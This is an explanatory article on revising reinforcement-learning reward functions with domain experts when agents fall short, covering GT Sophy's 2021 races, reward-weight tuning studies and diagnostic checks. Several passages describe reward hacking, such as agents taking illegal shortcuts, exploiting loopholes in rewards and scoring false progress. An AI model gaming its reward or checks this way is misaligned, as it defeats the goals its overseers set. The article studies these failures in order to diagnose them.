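# Revising reward functions with domain experts when a reinforcement-learning agent falls short of human experts

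## Rewards, expert benchmarks and the cycle of revision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. People write the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers, and training moves the agent towards the behaviour that collects the most total reward. Sometimes the trained agent still does worse than human experts. Its developers then often rewrite the reward function, retrain the agent and compare it with the experts again, and they may repeat this cycle many times. The process involves a reward designer, usually a data scientist or engineer, who writes and edits the function, and a domain expert, such as a racing driver or a physician, who knows what good performance looks like.

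### A car on a track

Suppose an agent has to drive a simulated car around one lap of a track. At each short time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation that might include the car's speed, heading and distance from the edge of the track. It picks an action, such as a steering angle and an amount of throttle. The simulator works out where the car goes next, and the reward function assigns a number to that step. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, which is more or less random at the start of training. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from one run, which goes from the starting line to the finish or to a crash.

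Training does not aim at a high reward on any single step. It aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here τ is the trajectory, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. The same policy can produce different trajectories because tyres slip and other cars move unpredictably, so the goal of training is to raise the expected return, the average over all these trajectories. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return for a given reward function and discount factor, so changing either can make a different policy optimal.

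### The task metric and the reward

People who commission a racing agent care about task metrics such as lap times and crashes, which need not appear in the reward. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, a study at the games company Electronic Arts, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) judged a simulated car by how often it finished a lap without crashing or running out of time, how often it left the road, and how long a lap took. Their reward had four components, none of which was lap time: a bonus for speed and acceleration, a penalty for leaving the track, a bonus for holding a chosen position across the width of the road, and a bonus for following a line laid down in advance.

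The behavior with the higher return is not always the one people prefer. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a toy case in which a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash. A car that drives for four steps and then crashes has a return of 3, while a car that stays parked has a return of 0. Passengers would presumably choose the parked car, but a designer who looked only at returns would consider the crash an improvement.

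Using the task metric as the reward would give the agent 1 for a finished lap and 0 otherwise. Designers rarely use such a sparse reward because it can be hard to learn from, according to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). A car that steers at random almost never completes a lap, so nearly every trajectory scores zero, and the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring a run that reached the third corner to one that hit the first wall. Even if the car does finish a lap, the single 1 at the end doesn't show which actions deserved the credit, and a competent lap in the Electronic Arts simulator takes about 850 steps. Discounting makes this worse, because with γ at 0.99 the final 1 is worth only about 0.0002 at the starting line.

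Designers get around the problem by using dense rewards, which give some feedback at most steps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between how easy a reward is to learn from and how well it matches the designer's intentions. Finding a workable balance usually takes trial and error.

### Adding the pieces up

Most hand-written rewards take the form of a weighted sum:

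r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f measures one aspect of a step, such as speed or contact with another car, and each w is a reward weight, which sets how much that aspect counts. Afonso and colleagues point out that this separates what the designer measures from how strongly the designer enforces it. It also lets people revise a reward by changing only a few numbers.

Those numbers set exchange rates between outcomes, whether or not anyone intended them to. One published driving reward that Knox reproduces gives the agent (v − 40)/40 at each step, where v is its speed, from 40 to 80 km/h. It adds 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle, and subtracts 0.25 for changing lane and 10 for a collision. The reward for ten steps at top speed, or the bonus for twenty overtakes, therefore cancels the penalty for one collision. A driving instructor could object to these trade-offs without knowing anything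 about machine learning.

Real tasks tend to need many reward components. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists eight for GT Sophy, an agent Sony built for the Gran Turismo racing games that has beaten top human players. The agent earns reward for progress along the track and for gaining places, and loses reward when it drops places. It also loses reward for putting a tyre off the course, hitting a wall, causing a collision and being in any collision. Two more penalties discourage jerky steering. One grows with the size of each change in steering angle, and the other with how often the steering changes direction in a short time.

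Road driving is a harder case. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, journey time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car, and adds that regulators, manufacturers and pedestrians would weigh these differently. The components also conflict, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats resolving those conflicts as a separate problem whose answer may change with the region and the weather.

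### What counts as the experts' level

Judging whether an agent falls short of human experts requires measuring the experts. The most direct way is to have a skilled person do the task and record the score. Ma and colleagues used a player who had been playing Gran Turismo games for over 25 years and whose results usually place them among the best 5% in the world. In a four-lap race against 19 computer-driven cars, starting from last place, this player ended an average of 549 metres from the leading car. The best GT Sophy agent ended much closer, at an average of 318 metres.

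But a finishing position doesn't show how the driver got there, and the team saw some of its agents gain ground by taking illegal shortcuts. So they also recorded how long each agent touched other cars and how long it was off the course, and they moved any agent that exceeded a limit to last place. They took the limits from the worst of five GT Sophy agents, and they acknowledge that this favours Sophy in the comparison.

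Sportsmanship is hard to measure by counting, and developers of agents for commercial games usually ask expert human judges to rate it. Ratings can cover qualities that nobody has managed to write as a formula, but they are noisy. When Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of recorded drives, the judges agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. A designer who revises the reward to satisfy one judge may therefore be acting on a preference that the next judge would reverse.

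Judges also miss things that video doesn't show well. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters watched clips of simulated robots. Their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had done the task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done it naturally. On tasks where a robot assists a patient, the raters' scores matched the measured results poorly. The paper's explanation is that success on these tasks depends on things like contact force, which are hard to see in a clip.

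A third option is to compare the agent with a controller that experts have already built. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, gives the example of an agent that runs an industrial plant, where the existing rule-based controller is the natural benchmark. Using software as the benchmark allows far more trials than a person would sit through. Sony's team, for example, ran a hundred races against opponents supplied by the game's developers. But such software captures only part of the experts' skill. Rules written years ago for normal operation may fall well short of what a good operator does in an emergency, so an agent that beats the rules may still be worse than the operator.

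### One turn of the cycle

Knox breaks the process into four steps. The designer writes a candidate reward, picks a learning algorithm, trains a policy and, if the policy is not right, changes the reward and starts again. The practice is jokingly called "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

For the car, the first reward might be a bonus for speed and a penalty for leaving the track. The designer trains an agent and then runs the finished policy many times, because a single good lap could be luck. Afonso and colleagues ran 50 test episodes on each of five random seeds. Suppose the agent is quick on the straights but keeps sliding off at a hairpin where the human driver loses no time. The driver watches and says that it brakes too late. The designer can respond by changing a weight or by rewriting, deleting or adding a component.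 A heavier off-track penalty might fix the problem. A new term for approach speed might also work, though it would write one driver's technique into the goal. The designer then retrains the agent and repeats the same tests on the new policy.

Each round of revision is slow because judging a reward this way means training an agent on it until learning levels off, as Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A production version of GT Sophy takes about ten days to train on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma and colleagues, who used language models for much of the revising, tried several rewards in a row, giving each candidate a fifth of the usual training and running only the final choice in full. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers generally do something similar, settling on a reward after short runs and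 then training for longer than they tested. If so, they choose the reward that works best early in training, which may not be the one that works best at the end.

### Who contributes what

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes how domain experts and reinforcement-learning practitioners usually divide the work. The domain expert, who typically does not know reinforcement learning, expresses preferences, constraints and desired outcomes. The practitioner then writes or selects a reward function that satisfies them.

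Reinforcement-learning specialists and game designers developed GT Sophy's reward together over time, drawing on both kinds of knowledge. The game's designers defined leaving the course as having any one of the four tyres off the racing area. Deciding who is to blame for a collision also takes knowledge of motorsport, but the reward designer must turn that blame into a number. Sony penalised any contact, and further penalised an at-fault car by the square of the difference in velocity between the two cars.

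The two roles overlap in setting the weights, because this technical tuning also decides how much speed is worth how much risk, and a data scientist has no special authority on that. Taylor wants the two sides to define the problem together and refine it over several rounds, and lists better ways of drawing out what experts know as an open research question. Afonso and colleagues note that weights that used to work may stop working when a game's levels or physics change, so tuning may have to start over even after release.

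### How common this is, and what the textbook advises

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The other main evidence is a review by Knox and colleagues of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. Eight of the research teams explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or components by hand until the agent drove acceptably. Later researchers sometimes overstate this as a finding about all 19 papers, although the other eleven teams did not explain their process. Both samples are small and depend on people's own accounts, but it would be surprising if few practitioners designed rewards by trial and error.

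Many researchers never face this problem because, as Roy observes, most report results on standard benchmarks that come with a reward function already written. They run into it when they try a real application. Researchers are also taught little about it. Knox and colleagues counted only four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, on designing a reward when there is no known performance metric to start from.

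The textbook gives one firm piece of advice, which Booth and colleagues quote, that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." Hints about good technique belong elsewhere, for instance in the policy the agent starts from. But in 13 of the 19 driving papers, Knox and colleagues found components that rewarded a manner of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or steering straight at all times. This is reward shaping, the use of extra reward terms to guide learning, and it can discourage good behaviour. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Sutton and Barto themselves add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their example agents, and when Booth's team watched 30 experts design a reward, nearly all of them added hints too.

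Knox and colleagues object in principle to designing rewards by trial and error, because the reward defines the problem and should not change to suit one attempt at solving it. They allow two exceptions. Designers may freely tune shaping terms that they keep separate from the true reward, because those terms are part of the solution. They may also revise the true reward when watching an agent has changed their minds about what they want. For example, a racing team might see its agent win by cutting corners, realise that it never wrote down any objection to that, and add a penalty. The team would be correcting its statement of the goal. If it added the penalty because lap times improved, it would be fitting the goal to the agent, even though the code may be identical.

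## Finding out whether the reward is to blame

When an agent does worse than an expert, the reward may be wrong, but the learning algorithm might also have missed behaviour that would have earned more, or the designer may have stopped training too soon. Watching the agent often can't show which of these is to blame. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching exercises, shows this with an agent that can end its run in a pit. Editing one line of code makes the pit give a reward, and heading for it becomes the best policy only if that reward is more than 7.774. With a reward of 20, the agent learned to seek the nearest pit in all ten training runs, which was the correct response to a bad reward. With a reward of 5, it also went for the pit, but only because it had not trained well enough to find something better. The people who wrote the exercise at first mistook the second result for reward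 hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

That problem was small enough for them to compute the optimal policy exactly and compare the agent with it. Nobody can do that for a helicopter or a racing car, but a human expert can serve as a rougher standard.

### Scoring the expert under the agent's reward

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a book of practical advice, Andrew Ng (2022) describes a check he calls the Optimization Verification test. It applies to any system that uses a formula to score possible outputs and searches for the one with the highest score. Suppose someone says "I love machine learning" and a speech recogniser writes "I love robots". The engineer scores both sentences with the formula. If the correct sentence has the higher score, the search failed to find it. If not, the scoring formula is wrong, and a better search would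 not help.

In reinforcement learning the reward function does the scoring and the learning algorithm does the searching. An expert's trajectory stands in for the correct sentence. The designer records the expert doing the task, runs the reward function over the recording, does the same for the agent, and compares the totals:

- If R(expert) > R(agent), the reward already ranks the better performance higher, and training failed to find it. The designer should work on training.
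- If R(expert) ≤ R(agent), the agent has done at least as well by the reward while doing worse at the task. The designer should work on the reward.

A tie counts against the reward because it gives the learning algorithm no signal favoring the better performance. The expert only has to be better than the agent, not optimal. The comparison also requires no retraining, so it is much faster than trying out a revision, which takes days.

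### A helicopter landing in numbers

Ng's example is a helicopter that has to land with its engine off, a manoeuvre that human pilots practise in case of engine failure. The reward has to trade off the smoothness of the landing against its accuracy and the comfort of the passengers, and a crash might score −1,000. Suppose the agent lands safely but hard, and everyone agrees that the pilot's landing was better. Here are some invented measurements, with scores under two possible rewards:

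| | Touchdown speed | Distance from target | Score under reward A | Score under reward B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | 0.5 m/s | 4 m | 70 | 57.5 |
| Agent | 2 m/s | 2 m | 50 | 70 |

Reward A is 100 − 20 × speed − 5 × distance. The pilot scores 100 − 10 − 20 = 70 and the agent scores 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. The agent failed to find a possible landing worth 20 more points, so the designer has no reason yet to change the weights. Longer training, a different algorithm or more practice at the last few metres of the descent might help.

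Reward B is 100 − 5 × speed − 10 × distance, which gives the pilot 100 − 2.5 − 40 = 57.5 and the agent 100 − 10 − 20 = 70. The agent did better than the pilot by this measure, and better training would probably make it land even closer to the target, and perhaps harder. The pilot landed 1.5 m/s more softly and 2 m further away, so the pilot scores higher only if 1.5 times the speed weight exceeds 2 times the distance weight, which means the speed weight must be more than 4/3 of the distance weight. In reward B it is half. One pair of landings gives only this one condition, but designers can score many pairs at once.

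The same two landings lead to opposite conclusions under the two rewards, so complaints about hard landings are not enough to justify raising the penalty for them. One landing may also be a fluke, so Ng recommends going through many errors and counting how many come from the scoring formula and how many from the search. If 95% come from the scoring formula, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the errors.

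Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* adds a check that has to come first. Engineers usually train a helicopter controller in a simulator, which may be inaccurate. If the controller flies well in simulation and badly on the real aircraft, the simulator is at fault. A team that skipped this check might spend months improving an algorithm that was working properly, because the agent's real landings would score below the pilot's and the comparison would suggest that training was the problem.

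### What the comparison can miss

The expert's recording has to include every quantity the reward function uses. If a driving reward includes a penalty for tyre slip, a video of an expert's lap can't be scored unless someone also logged the slip of each tyre. Getting this data is easiest in a game or simulator, where the person and the agent drive the same car, but even there they may not have the same controls. In Gran Turismo, human experts change gear and adjust the traction control, and GT Sophy could do neither. An expert might therefore score higher by driving in ways the agent can't copy, in which case the remedy would be to give the agent more controls.

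Knox and colleagues need no recordings because they compare any two trajectories that people can easily rank, including imaginary ones. They used nine published rewards for autonomous driving to score a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine. For an agent that already misbehaves, they suggest scoring its actual trajectory against a version edited as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. This can be more informative than a comparison with an expert, because a pilot's trajectory differs from the agent's in dozens of ways besides the bad behaviour. However, the designer has to make sure the edited version is physically possible.

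If the expert outscores the agent, that shows only that the reward ranks those two behaviours correctly. Reward A ranked the two landings correctly, but it has no term for passenger comfort. Suppose the team improves the training and the agent now descends violently but touches down exactly on target at 1 m/s. It scores 100 − 20 − 0 = 80 and beats the pilot. The reward already had this flaw, but the earlier agent wasn't good enough to exploit it. The team therefore needs to repeat the test whenever training improves.

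Something like this happened to the two driving rewards that ranked the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues next asked how often a car could crash before each reward would favour leaving it parked. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and the strictest tolerated about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where this standard is unfair.)

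*CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem with a reward model that scores robots from images. The model separated successes from failures, and the robot's success rate rose during training, but the robot also acted on the wrong object more often. Most of its early failures made little progress and scored low. Acting on the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher, so training increased it along with successes. The paper recommends checking, before training, how a reward scores the agent's own failures. Scoring an expert's recording would not have revealed the problem, because an expert picks up the right object.

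When adding up the rewards, the designer also has to apply the discount factor the agent trained with. GT Sophy's was 0.9896 at ten decisions a second, so a reward one minute away counts for about 0.2% of an immediate one. A lap of its longest track takes more than three minutes. Comparing totals for whole laps could therefore give a different result from the comparison that mattered in training, so it makes more sense to start shortly before the agent goes wrong.

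Many published results don't allow even a basic diagnosis. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight driving papers whose rewards included shaping terms, and only three reported the return their agents earned. The others reported measures such as collisions, so a reader can't tell whether crashing earned the agents a higher return.

### When training is the problem

If the expert scores higher, the designer still has to find out what went wrong, and many parts of training could be at fault. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), the *Nature* paper that introduced GT Sophy, gives two examples of design choices that mattered. The agent would not have been faster than the best human on the Lago Maggiore track without a change to the learning algorithm, which normally predicts only the average future reward, so that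 it predicted a spread of possible rewards. The way the researchers described the road ahead to the agent also affected its lap times.

An agent may also fall short because it needs more training. The team trained 15 agents on Maggiore that differed only in their random starting point. All 15 eventually became faster than any human, most of them within 10 days, but the slowest took 25. Someone who gave up on that agent after two weeks might have started rewriting a reward that worked. Even after an agent's overall performance levelled off, its saved versions still differed slightly in skills such as overtaking or taking a difficult corner, and a team can lose a race by picking the wrong version.

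### GT Sophy loses to four human drivers

On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo players in Tokyo. They ran three races, scored from 10 points for first place down to 1 for last, with double points in the final race at the Circuit de la Sarthe. The humans won 86 to 70.

The agents were fast. GT Sophy beat all three human challengers in separate time trials, where each driver had the track to themselves. It also won the first two team races, and the points scale implies that it led 40 to 38 going into Sarthe. There the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh and took 48 points to the agents' 30, even though GT Sophy had qualified with a lap nearly 1.5 seconds faster than theirs.

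Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes how the team worked out what had gone wrong. The simplest fault to trace occurred on lap 6, when one of the cars, Sophy Jaune, spun off the course. The team found in the telemetry logs that the car had changed policies in the middle of a corner. Each agent had one policy for driving alone and another, more cautious one for driving in traffic. Sophy Jaune had entered the corner at the solo policy's speed and position, and the traffic policy could not handle the car from there. The team had originally used two policies because its traffic policy was too slow. It now trained a single policy for both situations, using a neural network with four layers instead of two, and adjusted the mix of training scenarios to cover both. The deeper network took longer to train but eventually drove as fast as the old solo policy.

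The second problem was that the agents drove too slowly when another car was well ahead. The team got a clue when Sophy Jaune, alone at the back after its spin, set the fastest lap of the night. They suspected that the agents were slowing down for other cars even when those cars were too far away to pose a danger. They built a test with an opponent about 60 metres ahead, and the agent slowed down again. The team then searched the replay buffer, the store of recent experience that the agent learns from, and found very few situations with an opponent 30 to 75 metres in front. The agent had come to rely on an input that signalled only that some car was within 75 metres, instead of more precise inputs for the car's distance and speed. The team deleted the crude signal, added training scenarios in which the agent had to catch a distant car, and added tests to reject any policy that slowed down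 unnecessarily.

On the last lap, another car, Sophy Orange, overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place. Yamanaka attacked again on the final straight, and the logs show that the agent braked and let him through. The team recreated the situation in a test, went back to the training data, and found many of the same causes as before, plus a new one. GT Sophy had practised against opponents that could not catch up once they were behind, so a car it had overtaken had hardly ever passed it again. The team trained stronger, well-behaved opponents for it to practise against and added a test for needless braking in this situation.

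The rematch took place 111 days after the defeat, with the same drivers, cars and tracks. GT Sophy finished first and second in all three races and won 104 to 52.

### Was the reward at fault?

The post-mortem does not mention scoring human laps under GT Sophy's reward, but enough about the reward is public to guess how they would have compared with the agent's. A car that spins makes no progress and is penalized for leaving the course, so a driver who stayed on the road would almost certainly have scored higher. This suggests that the reward was not to blame.

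A bad reward can also cause this kind of slowness. Wurman and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for progress would learn to follow a fast opponent, which earns a lot of reward without risking a crash, so they added a bonus for gaining ground on other cars. That bonus applied only to opponents up to 40 metres ahead. At Sarthe, GT Sophy hung back 60 metres behind, where driving slowly only lost it reward for progress. A designer who saw only that it hung back could reasonably have decided that the bonus was too small. GT Sophy's solo laps showed that it could go faster, and they are better evidence than a human's laps because they came from the same car with the same controls. Together with the gap in the replay buffer, this makes a fairly strong case that training was the cause.

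The agent's braking in front of Yamanaka is harder to classify. The reward took points away for losing ground to a nearby car, which should have discouraged braking. But it also penalised every collision, whoever caused it, so giving way may have been the better choice if a collision was likely. The agent had too little experience of cars coming from behind to judge how likely one was. Training against better opponents could fix the braking, but so could a different penalty, and the published evidence doesn't show which change was needed.

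Sony AI credits the agent's improvement in the rematch to changes in the network, inputs, training scenarios, practice opponents and tests for choosing policies, plus some tuning of training settings. It doesn't mention the reward. Wurman and colleagues give a similar list in *Nature*, but include "small modifications to some features and rewards". They also changed how many steps of actual reward the algorithm adds up before relying on its own forecast, from five to seven. This changed the learning algorithm rather than the reward, because the agent's goal stayed the same.

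Press accounts give a different explanation. According to *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)* (MIT Technology Review, 2022), penalties for reckless driving were a key reason for the July defeat, and learning to avoid them "made all the difference" in October. The article quotes Peter Wurman, who led the project, on the importance of etiquette, by which he means balancing aggression against timidity. In *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (Scientific American, 2022), Wurman similarly talks about respecting opponents without just giving way.

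The claim about penalties doesn't fit the infraction counts. MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic (2022), in *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, report that in July the agents received two collision infractions and one warning, against one infraction for the humans. In October, at Sarthe alone, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact and the humans one, plus two warnings. GT Sophy scored twice as many points as its opponents without a cleaner record. Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends (*Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*) that the agents lost in July because they were too timid, which matches two of the three faults in the post-mortem.

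There is better support for the broader claim that GT Sophy's driving became more courteous. Takuma Miyazono, who raced in both events, told MIT Technology Review that the agents pushed human drivers off the track in July but left just enough room in the corners in October. This improvement need not have come from a better reward, because the choice of training opponents can make an agent reckless or timid even when its reward stays the same. When MacAlpine and colleagues trained agents against different sets of opponents, those that practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that practised against aggressive cars learned to keep away from everyone and became uncompetitive.

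The timing also counts against the reward as the main explanation. The team made its largest known change to the collision penalties in the week before the July race, after test drivers warned that the agents would be disqualified, and then lost the race. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) also dates the redesign to that week.

The team clearly did some reward tuning between the races. MIT Technology Review describes them testing GT Sophy against top drivers every week or two before the rematch and adjusting it constantly. Wurman and colleagues say they tried many variations of the reward to get acceptable behaviour at the crowded start at Sarthe. They settled on one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that. This was surprising because the team had just traced a spin to a change of policy, though this change came at a fixed point.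 The separate starting policy was not clearly the reason they won. The agent in pole position collided with a human driver at the first chicane and dropped to last place, but still won. In a friendly race right after, the starting policy drove the whole distance with similar results.

The reward still mattered. When Wurman and colleagues removed the passing bonus from the October version, the agent became less competitive, and when they removed parts of the collision penalties, it drove too aggressively for the test drivers and stewards. These experiments show that the October agent needed those terms, but not how much the reward changes since July contributed. Measuring that would require training the October agent with the July reward, which the paper's experiments do not include. The changes probably contributed little, since the team called them small and found a likely cause outside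 the reward for each fault it traced.

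## Retuning the weights of an existing reward

When the reward does seem to be at fault, the smallest repair is to keep every component and change only their weights. This requires no new code, and the whole revision may be a single line, such as raising the off-track penalty from 10 to 20. Predicting how that change will affect the car's driving is much harder.

### Why a weight's effect is hard to predict

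Suppose a car has three options. Driving at full speed earns 100 per lap, but the car leaves the road on 10% of laps. Driving carefully earns 80, and the car leaves the road on 1% of laps. Staying parked earns nothing. If the penalty for leaving the road is P, the expected returns are 100 − 0.1P, 80 − 0.01P and 0. Fast driving is best until P reaches about 222, careful driving is best from there up to 8,000, and above that the car should park. A designer could raise the penalty from 10 to 200 and see no change, raise it to 250 and see the car switch to careful driving, and then multiply it by 30 with no further effect. A real car has many more options, so its behavior usually changes in smaller steps as the penalty rises, but it can still change abruptly.

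Those figures are for a car that already drives well. Suppose a beginner earns 20 before it slides off, and slides off on nine laps out of ten. If the penalty for sliding off is P, its expected return is 20 − 0.9P, which is negative once P exceeds about 22. With a penalty of 100, fast driving is still the optimal policy, but the beginner loses more by moving than it gains, so it may learn to stay parked before it drives well enough to earn a positive return.

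In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) mapped how reward weights and learning settings together affect success in Lunar Lander, a standard test in which an agent lands a simulated spacecraft on a pad. They varied one reward weight and one learning setting at a time, trying 100 values of each and training ten agents for every combination. In some places, a small change in these values turned success into failure. Some ranges of weights failed whatever the learning setting, and the best weight for distance from the pad varied widely with the learning settings. The best weight for tilting was mostly near zero, although its default is 100, so adjusting it carefully would have wasted a designer's time.

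Tuning the weights sometimes helps less than tuning the learning settings. When Dierkes and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to wipe a table, automatic tuning of the weights alone raised its score from 101 to 108, out of a maximum of 142. Tuning the learning settings alone raised it to 132, and tuning both raised it to 136. With a simulated humanoid, tuning the weights helped more than tuning the settings under one learning algorithm and less under another. The researchers found no pattern that a designer could use to predict which would help more.

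Other tasks are less sensitive to the exact weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, found that distance weights spanning three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, as long as the reward had no penalty for effort. With such a penalty, too large a weight made the agent fail the task. Similarly, the three-option car behaves the same way over a wide range of penalties until one passes a threshold. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a driving agent avoided an accident in 81.8% of tests. Raising its safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered that figure, probably because the agent became too cautious.

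### An expert and a language model tune the same car

At Electronic Arts, Afonso and colleagues gave the same tuning job to one human expert and o3, a language model from OpenAI. The car had to lap the track as fast as possible without leaving it. The reward had the four components described earlier: speed, leaving the road, position across the road, and following a set line. Each tuner proposed four weights, the team trained an agent on them, and the tuner received a written summary of the results but no video. The summary listed all the earlier weights alongside the share of laps the car had finished, the share on which it had left the road or run out of time, its average speed, and the number of steps in a completed lap.

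Round 0 was a guess made without feedback, and five revisions followed:

| Round | Expert's off-road penalty | Expert: finished | Expert: left the road | Expert: ran out of time | o3: finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 6.0% | 94.0% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 13.6% | 83.2% | 3.2% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 66.0% | 29.2% | 4.8% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 86.8% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 72.4% |
| 4 | 50 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0% | 76.8% |
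| 5 | 100 | 26.0% | 22.0% | 52.0% | 80.4% |

The expert began with a speed bonus and an off-road penalty, both with a weight of 1, and set the other two weights to zero. The car never finished a lap. In round 1 the expert turned on the bonus for following the line, and the car got moving but usually left the road. From then on, the expert changed only the off-road penalty. With the penalty at 50, the car finished 93.6% of its laps, in an average of 850 steps. (The appendix repeats the results for a penalty of 10 under the penalty of 20, which looks like a copying slip.)

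The language model made most of its progress in its first revision. Performance then dropped and recovered slowly, and the model made smaller changes than the expert did. Its last agent finished 80.4% of laps in an average of 855 steps, making it about as fast as the expert's best agent but less reliable.

### The collapse in the last round

The expert then doubled the penalty again, and the success rate fell to 26.0%. The appendix reports that the car finished an average of 13.00 laps out of 50 across five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.68. The only five whole numbers that fit those figures are 50, 15, 0, 0 and 0, so the car finished every lap on one seed and none on three. The paper doesn't state outright that each seed was a separate training run, but it is hard to see how a single policy could produce such different results on the same track.

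If they were separate runs, a penalty of 100 allowed perfect driving but made agents unlikely to learn it, as would be expected if most of them had got stuck as beginners. That would also fit with the car running out of time on more than half of all laps, and with its average speed on laps where it left the road falling from 127 to 48 km/h. In that case, scoring a good lap under the final reward would have pointed to training as the problem. Starting from the agent trained with a penalty of 50 and then raising the penalty might have avoided the collapse. The paper also does not call the final reward flawed, and attributes the collapse to the brittleness of large manual changes.

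The split between seeds also makes the published error margins too narrow. The range for the last round's success rate, about 21% to 32%, is calculated as if the 250 test laps were independent, but the 50 laps by the same policy tend to succeed or fail together. Some of the variation in the language model's results between 62% and 80% could therefore be luck.

The study also had only one expert, and the expert and the language model each went through the process once. Another expert might have stopped at 50. The study shows that both an expert and a language model can turn a poor set of weights into a good one within a few rounds, but not which is better or how often experts overshoot.

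Overshooting matters less if the team keeps its best earlier version. Saving the old weights and the trained agent is easy, and the tuner in the study was told to go back to a more successful run if a change didn't help. Under that rule, the expert would have finished with 93.6%, well ahead of the language model. But the best of several noisy results is partly luck, so the winner needs a fresh test. Dierkes and colleagues used three seeds to judge each candidate during their search, then retrained the winner on ten new ones. In some experiments they also subtracted the standard deviation of an agent's results from its average, so that erratic agents scored lower. For one humanoid agent, this cut the variation from 12% of the average to 1% without lowering the average.

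### Scoring the weights before training

Each tuner at Electronic Arts had to wait for an agent to train before learning what a change had done. Muslimani and colleagues proposed a faster check in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It extends the comparison between one expert trajectory and one agent trajectory to many pairs. A domain expert says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the candidate reward ranks the same pairs by their returns. Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings, then measures how well the two agree:

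σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the expert and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's judgement. A score of 1 means complete agreement, −1 means the reward reverses every judgement, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose the reward for a drive is its speed score minus w for each time the car leaves the road. An expert has compared five pairs of drives, with these invented results:

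| Pair | Better drive | Worse drive | Returns at w = 5 | Returns at w = 10 | Returns at w = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | speed 60, off 0 times | speed 70, off 3 times | 60 and 55 | 60 and 40 | 60 and −20 |
| 2 | speed 80, off once | speed 60, off 0 times | 75 and 60 | 70 and 60 | 50 and 60 |
| 3 | speed 50, off 0 times | speed 55, off once | 50 and 50 | 50 and 45 | 50 and 25 |
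| 4 | speed 70, off once | speed 50, off 0 times | 65 and 50 | 60 and 50 | 40 and 50 |
| 5 | speed 75, off 0 times | speed 90, off twice | 75 and 80 | 75 and 70 | 75 and 30 |

When w is 5, the reward ranks pairs 1, 2 and 4 as the expert does, ties pair 3 and reverses pair 5. So P = 3, Q = 1, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, and the score is (3 − 1) / √(5 × 4), or about 0.45. When w is 10, the reward ranks all five pairs as the expert does, and the score is 1. When w is 30, the reward reverses pairs 2 and 4 because it penalizes a single mistake more than the expert would, and the score drops to (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2.

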